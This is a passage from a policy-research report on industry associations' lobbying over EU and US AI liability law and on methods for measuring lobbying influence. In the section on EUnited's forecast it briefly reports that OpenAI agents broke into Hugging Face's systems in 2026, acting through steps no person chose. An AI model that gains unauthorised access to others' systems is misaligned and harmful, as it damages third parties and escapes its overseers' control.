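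Bitkom's position on the AILD changed within two months. In its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine Richtlinie* (2022), dated 28 November, Bitkom saw no gaps in existing law and predicted that the directive would massively slow the spread of AI. It described this as its long-held view, so the September press release is the exception. That release may have expressed relief that the Commission had not proposed strict liability. But the November paper opened by stating that questions about liability, above all, had made companies hesitant about AI. This was close to the Commission's case for the directive, and Bitkom did not explain why liability questions would make companies hesitate if the law had no gaps.

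Other business groups negotiated over the AI Liability Directive (AILD). Ibec's *DETE Consultation on the AI Liability Directive* (2023), from the Irish employers' group, asks for clearer definitions and suggests that claimants should have to disclose evidence too. BusinessEurope went further in April 2023. It accepted that opaque AI could make it hard to assign liability and supported a fault-based regime for AI in principle. It also wanted lawmakers to deal with systems that keep learning after sale under the AILD and the AI Act instead of the Product Liability Directive (PLD). But it still thought the Commission was acting on a "theoretical concern".

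This preference makes sense as a choice between two proposals, because the AILD would have required claimants to prove fault, whereas under the PLD a defect is enough. An association that expected the PLD to cover software had a reason to speak favorably of the AILD, as long as the AILD might replace part of the PLD instead of adding to it.

### Citing the new directive against the AILD

By autumn 2023, Parliament and the Council had both decided to include software in the PLD. CCIA Europe's *Recommendations for Trilogues on the Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023) still calls removing standalone software the better choice, but mostly discusses the terms of liability. CCIA wanted compensation for lost data only for irreversible losses above €1,000, and wanted a developer's liability to end with the software's intended lifecycle. AmCham EU's *Statement on the Product Liability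 Directive* (5 October 2023) supported many of the changes but said the group remained "deeply concerned" about others.

The associations then reversed their argument. In *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, a paper dated 4 December 2024, the federation of German industry (BDI) argued that the new PLD had massively extended liability for software and AI, so it saw no need for the AILD. Eight weeks later AmCham EU described the PLD as "already expanding liability rules to AI" and joined CCIA Europe and ten other associations in calling for the AILD's withdrawal. When the Commission agreed, CCIA Europe welcomed the decision and asked for more simplification, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

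AmCham EU's opposition was consistent in substance. In January 2022 it had asked that any AI liability law cover only serious safety risks from physical products, apply identically in every country and exclude dealings between businesses, and the AILD met none of these conditions.

The associations' reasons are harder to reconcile. If the old rules left no gap in 2022, extending them to software cannot have closed one by 2025. If the extension did close a gap, the associations were wrong at least to deny that there was a problem, and perhaps also to oppose the extension. They could have avoided this inconsistency by arguing that neither directive was necessary but that two were worse than one, and their 2025 statement comes close to this.

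The associations also kept asking lawmakers to wait, though not always for the same thing. In 2021, Bitkom wanted the Commission to halt the PLD revision until the AI Act was final. AmCham EU wanted the AI Act adopted and implemented before anyone considered AI liability rules. By late 2024 the AI Act was law, and BDI wanted a new evaluation only after companies had applied both it and the PLD. AmCham EU can reasonably argue that its condition is still unmet, since lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

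Some associations did not follow this path. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, had accepted in March 2023 that digital technology warranted a revision of the PLD, but it still signed the 2025 statement. DIHK's position has hardly changed. DIHK (2026) repeated its December 2022 complaint that the PLD shifts the balance against companies without sound reasons. Bitkom now works on the details of legislation. In its comments on the German *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), it objected that the draft's word for a manufacturer's agreement to a modification was not a legal term.

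### New technology or the legislative calendar

AI improved enormously over these years, so the associations might have changed their positions because the technology had changed. The dates give little support to this explanation:

| Change of position | Nearest step in the legislation | Nearest development in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitkom rejects the AILD, 28 November 2022 | Commission's proposal, two months earlier | ChatGPT, two days later |
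| AmCham EU and CCIA Europe turn to the terms of the PLD, October and November 2023 | Parliament's committees vote on 9 October, and trilogues begin | GPT-4, in March |
| BDI cites the new PLD against the AILD, 4 December 2024 | The PLD enters into force four days later | Early AI agents that can operate a computer, in October |
| AmCham EU and CCIA Europe call for withdrawal, January 2025 | Parliament's internal market committee debates the AILD on 28 January | OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, on 23 January |

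ChatGPT cannot have changed Bitkom's position, because Bitkom wrote before ChatGPT existed. The last two rows of the table fit either explanation. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a lively committee debate the day before the associations published their statement, but AI agents were also in the news that week.

Associations write when lawmakers ask for comments or are about to vote, so their papers would cluster around those dates even if something other than the legislative calendar had changed their positions. The content of the papers is therefore better evidence of why positions changed than their timing.

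The associations wrote almost nothing about new capabilities. BusinessEurope's long paper of April 2023, published a month after GPT-4, does not discuss chatbots. In November 2023, CCIA Europe used sports apps and the software in smart products to show how varied software was. The January 2025 statement does not mention agents. None of the three documents discusses catastrophic harm or the possibility that AI might soon become much more capable. BDI said it was intervening because the EU institutions had taken up the AILD again, and then cited the laws they had passed in the meantime.

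Robots are also absent from the liability papers. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO signed a commercial agreement to use Digit, a humanoid robot that carries containers, in its warehouses. Many people would have found such a machine far-fetched in 2017. The liability papers of the following months don't mention the agreement, although BusinessEurope and BDI both speak for firms that might buy such robots.

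Associations discussed new dangers when bills addressed them. CalChamber's coalition wrote about biological weapons because SB 1047 covered them, and CCIA wrote about AI companions because Connecticut's SB 5 did. The timing and content of the associations' statements therefore fit the legislative calendar better than the appearance of new dangers.

Technology may still have mattered indirectly. Work on the AILD waited for the AI Act, and negotiators on that act spent part of 2023 on general-purpose models, which ChatGPT had made urgent. Better AI also raised the value of the market that companies wanted to protect. The 2025 statement cites Europe's competitiveness and its ambitions for AI, and neither theme would have been as persuasive in 2017.

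### EUnited's forecast in 2026

The robot makers had at least made a prediction about the technology. In *EUnited Robotics warns against over-regulation of European robotics sector*, EUnited did not expect robots on the market in the next ten to fifteen years to be too autonomous for anyone to be accountable for them. That period has not ended, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction was right. The answer depends both on how autonomous machines become and on whether people can still answer for what they do.

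Robots have become more autonomous, but the ones at work mostly do narrow jobs. Digit's job at GXO, for example, was to move containers. Software has advanced much further. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026 took a long series of steps that no person had chosen one by one. EUnited was talking about robots, but the distinction between robots and software is becoming harder to keep, since developers now put the same kinds of AI model into robots.

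Bitkom's forecast has proved less accurate. In 2020 it expected AI to remain "weak" in the medium term, advising people or working within limits that people had set, so that human supervisors could correct errors before they did any harm. It thought that "strong" AI, able to do any mental task a person can and to leave the limits its developer had set, would probably not exist even in several decades. AI agents in 2026 do not fully meet that definition, but many of them act without a person checking each step. Bitkom had also written that rules for new high-risk systems should not come until such systems were about to reach the market. In its November 2022 paper, it did not address whether that time had come.

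EUnited has been right about accountability so far. It is publicly known whose agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Lawmakers have also made it harder for a company to blame the machine. California's AB 316 rules out that defence, and the new PLD makes manufacturers liable for products designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. But these rules are new, and EUnited had considered the existing ones "future-proof" for industrial robots.

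The forecast was also easier to get right than it looks, because the law assigns accountability. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was and however unpredictable the animal. Lawmakers can likewise decide who pays for harm caused by autonomous systems, even though autonomy makes it harder to show that someone was careless.

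AmCham EU came closer to this view than EUnited did. In December 2022, it argued that people are always involved, even with a highly autonomous AI system, and that the law can make them pay if a defect causes harm. This argument no longer depends on machines staying simple, but it does depend on the law making someone pay for the defect. In January 2022, AmCham EU had also defended the development risk defence as especially important for AI, because "it is impossible to test software for defects".

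Suppose a warehouse robot fails to recognise a visiting courier and harms them because of a flaw that no test known at the time could have revealed. The maker can rely on the development risk defence, and the warehouse operator was not careless, so the courier bears the loss unless a national law makes the operator strictly liable or has abolished the defence.

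## How much the associations influenced the final texts

In six of the seven episodes, the associations got at least one thing they had asked for. The exception is the campaign for federal preemption, which has so far failed in Congress. Political scientists would need further evidence to call any of this influence, which they usually define as a causal link between what a group wants and what happens. A request that lawmakers would have met anyway does not count.

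### Four ways to measure influence

The simplest method is to record what each group wanted and measure how close the law came to it. This can pick up secret lobbying, because any effect must appear in the law. But a group also gets credit for whatever governments, voters or other lobbies caused, so Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, expects the method to overestimate influence. It can also underestimate influence. If consumer groups were pushing hard for a stricter law, an association that kept the draft unchanged had influence but seems to have had none.

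Process tracing uses documents and interviews to follow a request step by step, from the letter to the meeting, the amendment and the vote. It is better at ruling out other causes, but lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the record, which a researcher may mistake for a lack of influence. The finding also depends on what the researcher considers important. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' forum that had opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills, which the EU then did not set up. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür suggests that it was influential, since it got what it wanted. Much of liability law consists of similar technical questions that determine who pays.

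A third method is to look for a group's own wording in the law. However, lobbyists and lawmakers may both have copied it from somewhere else. For example, industry wanted the AI Act to follow the OECD's definition of AI, and the act comes very close to it, but many EU governments belong to the OECD and had their own reasons to use its definition.

Researchers can also ask lobbyists and officials which groups had influence. Insiders may know about private conversations, but they report impressions and have motives of their own. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In EU trade policy, according to Dür, campaign groups complain that business has far more influence than they do, and business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups. There was a similar disagreement over the AILD, when Voss blamed industry lobbyists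 and Síkela pointed to the Council.

### Klüver's method and the Product Liability Directive

The political scientist Heike Klüver automated the first method so that it could be applied to thousands of groups. Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed comparing groups' positions with the final policy. According to Voltolini's *Book Review* (2013), Klüver's later book compares the Commission's first proposal, the final law, and groups' submissions to the Commission's consultation.

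Suppose a scale runs from 0, no new liability, to 10, a full reversal of the burden of proof. The Commission's proposal is at 6, an association's submission at 2, a consumer group's at 9 and the final law at 5. The association was 4 points from the proposal and is 3 points from the law, so it counts as successful. The consumer group counts as unsuccessful because its distance grew from 3 to 4.

A program called Wordfish places each text on a scale by how often it uses particular words. This works only if groups that want different things also use different words, which is doubtful for liability. BEUC, which wanted to reverse the burden of proof, and the industry associations, which wanted to keep it where it was, both wrote about it at length. Bunea and Ibenskas questioned the approach in 2015, and Klüver defended it the same year in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest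 group research*. Voltolini adds that the method misses groups that lobby without submitting texts and does not show how a successful group succeeded.

The main finding of Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), which covers 56 policy issues and 2,696 groups, is that lobbying success depends on the information, citizen support and economic power of a whole coalition. A coalition here means all the groups on the same side of an issue, whether or not they coordinate. On this view, any influence CCIA and BusinessEurope had on the PLD came from the combined resources of their whole side, so there is little point in asking whether CCIA's letter or BusinessEurope's paper changed it.

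The associations' apparent influence on the PLD depends heavily on whether the final text is compared with the 2022 proposal. The final text met, in full or in part, seven of eleven requests the associations made, which ranged from keeping standalone software out of the directive to curbing mass claims. Compared with the 2022 proposal, the baseline Klüver would use, it moved towards the associations on three requests (lost data, disclosure of evidence and open-source software), away from them on two (the burden of proof and the development risk defence), and hardly at all on the other six.

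The second count is fairer, but it leaves out anything the associations achieved before September 2022, by which time the Commission had already decided against reversing the burden of proof. Both counts also treat every request as equally important. Dür points out that a group that wins on only 20% of issues may still be influential if it cares most about those issues. Weighting requests by importance would make the associations look less influential, since software firms surely cared more about strict liability for standalone software than about who can claim for lost data.

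### Studies of AI lobbying

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, funding and other ties to universities in 10, and control over information in nine.

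In interviews, a congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another expert thought that perceived industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, which would give a joint letter more weight than separate letters from the same companies. Two experts in Europe said that larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions. If so, some of an association's apparent influence belongs to its biggest members.

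Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, in the sense of bending it against the public interest, though many worried about industry's influence. These are the impressions of a small group that the researchers found partly through their own contacts. The interviews also ended before most of the fight over SB 1047.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, both familiar from the liability debates. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and a count of news stories could not measure it, because reporters write about lobbying when it is visible.

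The study closest to the method of matching wording is *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. It compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 with industry's lobbying papers. Seven of the eight changes it examines align closely with the positions of tech companies and their lobby groups, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026). Both CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE had asked the Commission to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules until at least 12 months after the technical standards came out, and the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

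The figure of seven out of eight is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem, because the groups started from changes the Commission had proposed and then looked for lobbying papers that agreed. This method excluded requests that the Commission ignored, such as DIGITALEUROPE's request to move machinery and other products to Section B of the AI Act's list, which the Commission left out of the November proposal.

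Some of the matches between what lobbyists asked for and what the Commission proposed are also loose. Data protection law lets companies refuse excessive requests from people who want to see their own data. Google had suggested allowing refusal when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed allowing it when people use the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The German government had also lobbied for a limit. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves concluded that insurers had more influence than tech firms on the rules for automated decisions.

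Submissions are an imperfect record of what associations want. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which uses 857 submissions to the early consultations on the AI Act, raises the possibility that business associations overstate their concerns in public when they are unsure that private channels will work. An association that asks for more than it expects to get will look less successful, judged by its submission, than it considers itself to be.

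### Money and access

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* lists the companies and associations that declared lobbying budgets of at least €1 million a year in the EU's lobbying register as of May 2026. BusinessEurope declared at least €6 million, DIHK at least €4 million, BDI at least €3.5 million, the US Chamber €3 million and AmCham EU €1.5 million. The largest tech companies and associations together declared €73 million, 58% more than in 2020.

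The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million by 2025, and its number of full-time-equivalent lobbyists rose from 699 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Euronews (2025) reported that DIGITALEUROPE's budget grew by €1.2 million over the same two years.

These figures are rough. The register is not legally binding, and LobbyControl suspects that many companies declare too little. But after LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspicious entries in 2025, lobbyists added only about €2.5 million to their declarations, while reductions and deleted entries came to more than €45 million.

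Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Part of the growth may be relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who used to lobby on tech policy has probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. Individual companies can outspend associations. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first three months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

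None of these totals separates spending on liability from spending on data protection, competition or taxes. Dür cites a project that followed 98 issues in US politics and found that a group's money was a weak predictor of success and that business did only slightly better than other groups. Consistent with this, preemption failed in Congress twice in 2025, the year of record spending on AI lobbying.

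Industry also has more access to the Commission than civil society does. Companies accounted for 40% of meetings with the staff of EU commissioners in 2025, business associations for 29% and NGOs for 16%, according to Table.Media figures quoted by LobbyControl. Of the 138 people who attended five Commission workshops before the Digital Omnibus, 114 came from companies and nine from civil society organisations. BusinessEurope has had about 600 high-level meetings with the Commission since 2014, more than any other lobby group, but it failed to keep standalone software out of the Product Liability Directive.

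### The seven episodes compared

In the table below, evidence of influence is strong if lawmakers themselves attributed a change to opponents of the bill. It is moderate if lawmakers granted a specific request that they had not planned to grant, or that the associations had pressed hard, but something else could also explain the decision. It is weak if the result only matches the request.

| Episode | Main request | Result | Rival explanation | Evidence of influence |
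| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 robots resolution | No robot tax, no new liability rules | Tax dropped, liability options weakened but kept | Centre and right parties disliked the tax anyway | Weak |
| Product Liability Directive | Keep standalone software out, narrow the terms | Software in, some terms narrower | Governments and Parliament had their own concerns about litigation | None on software, moderate on details |
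| AI Liability Directive | Withdraw it | Withdrawn | Reluctant governments and the new Commission's drive to simplify | Moderate |
| AI Act | Exempt machinery, postpone the high-risk rules | Machinery moved to Section B, rules postponed | Merz and large manufacturers on machinery, late standards on the delay | Moderate on machinery, weak on the delay |
| SB 1047 | Veto it | Amended, then vetoed | Newsom's earlier doubts, Democrats in Congress, and Anthropic's role in the amendments | Moderate |
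| State laws after SB 1047 | Soften or veto | SB 53 softened, Connecticut's act narrowed but signed | Wiener needed Newsom's signature | Strong on SB 53, moderate on Connecticut's wording |
| Federal preemption | Override state AI laws | No federal law, one executive order | Trump already opposed strict state rules | None in Congress, weak on the order |

The evidence that trade associations influenced the final text is strong only for SB 53, because the Assembly committee itself explained why legislators narrowed the bill, though some of the opponents were not trade associations. The evidence is next strongest for the machinery exemption. The Commission had not proposed it and most governments had resisted it, so lobbying almost certainly mattered, but it is harder to tell whether VDMA and DIGITALEUROPE or Siemens persuaded Merz.

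Softening a law has a longer-lasting effect than stopping it. Stopping a law, as with the AILD and SB 1047, leaves companies under the old rules, but legislators can return to the subject, and California passed SB 53 within a year. A softened law settles the matter for a while. SB 53's reduced penalties, for example, are now in force, and New York has largely copied the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that postponing the AI Act gives industry time to weaken it further. Colorado's experience partly supports this, because legislators there first postponed the state's AI law and then replaced it. Wording changes attract the least attention and are the easiest to connect to a particular association. Connecticut's final definition of an AI companion, for example, meets CCIA's objection, although the state's business association had also been pressing for narrower provisions.

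### Allies and blocking

The associations did better when a government with power over the outcome already agreed with them. On the AI Liability Directive, DIGITALEUROPE could point to sceptical member states, and on machinery the German chancellor backed the associations' position. By contrast, all seven governments that spoke at the Commission's 2022 workshop on the Product Liability Directive wanted it to cover software, and it does. Support from large employers also helped but was not always essential, since few large firms outside the technology industry had much at stake in SB 1047.

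Support from political leaders makes the associations more likely to succeed, but it also makes their influence harder to prove. If Merz wanted the exemption for his own reasons, he might have pushed for it without any letter. Support also has to come from whoever makes the decision. The White House sided with the associations on preemption, but the Senate still rejected the moratorium.

Older research on the EU suggests that business wins less often than people assume. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, found that citizen groups did better than business at lobbying EU legislators. In their account, Parliament tended to want change while business defended the status quo. A study of 56 EU policy issues, based on 185 interviews and 818 media articles, found that citizen groups were also better than business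 at getting issues onto the agenda (summarised in The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*).

If that explanation is right, business should do better once the EU institutions stop wanting new rules. Something like this happened after the 2024 elections. Between 2022 and 2024 the associations fought the PLD and lost on the main point. In 2025 and 2026 many of the same associations made much the same arguments, but the political majority had changed, and the AILD was withdrawn and machinery exempted.

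The associations have also been better at blocking laws than at obtaining protection from state law or lawsuits, though the cases are few. The European Commission withdrew the AILD and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, each acting alone, and in 2025 Connecticut's governor helped stop an AI bill by threatening a veto. A lobby can block a bill this way by persuading one governor or the Commission, whereas federal preemption of state law would need the approval of both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president.

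Trade associations still often fail to block bills. Newsom signed SB 53, and Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 after trade associations had asked for a veto. Some provisions do favor industry. Colorado's new act protects developers against claims over uses they did not intend, although nobody outside the negotiations knows who proposed that rule. The machinery exemption is a weaker example, because it relieves manufacturers of safety duties but leaves them strictly liable for defective robots.

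### Records that would settle more

Most of the doubt in the table comes from missing documents. Lists of meetings in Brussels do not show what lobbyists asked for or how officials answered. Trilogue negotiators exchange drafts in private. In California, committee analyses name supporters and opponents but rarely connect an amendment to a request. Germany's lobby register does publish papers that lobbyists send to the government, including one with Google's proposed wording on data requests.

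Impact assessments can also help show the associations' influence. The one for the AILD shows that the Commission cited business opposition when it decided against reversing the burden of proof. The AI omnibus had no comprehensive assessment, as the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* points out, so there is less evidence for checking the Commission's reasons.

Some influence would leave no record even if every meeting had minutes. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably drafts reforms with the farmers' reaction in mind. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) notes that little research exists on groups that reach their goals without actively lobbying. If a legislator leaves a private right of action out of a bill because CalChamber would fight it, CalChamber has influenced the text without sending a letter.

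Other gaps would be easier to close. For example, the working group that negotiated Colorado's new liability rules could still publish its drafts and the comments it received.
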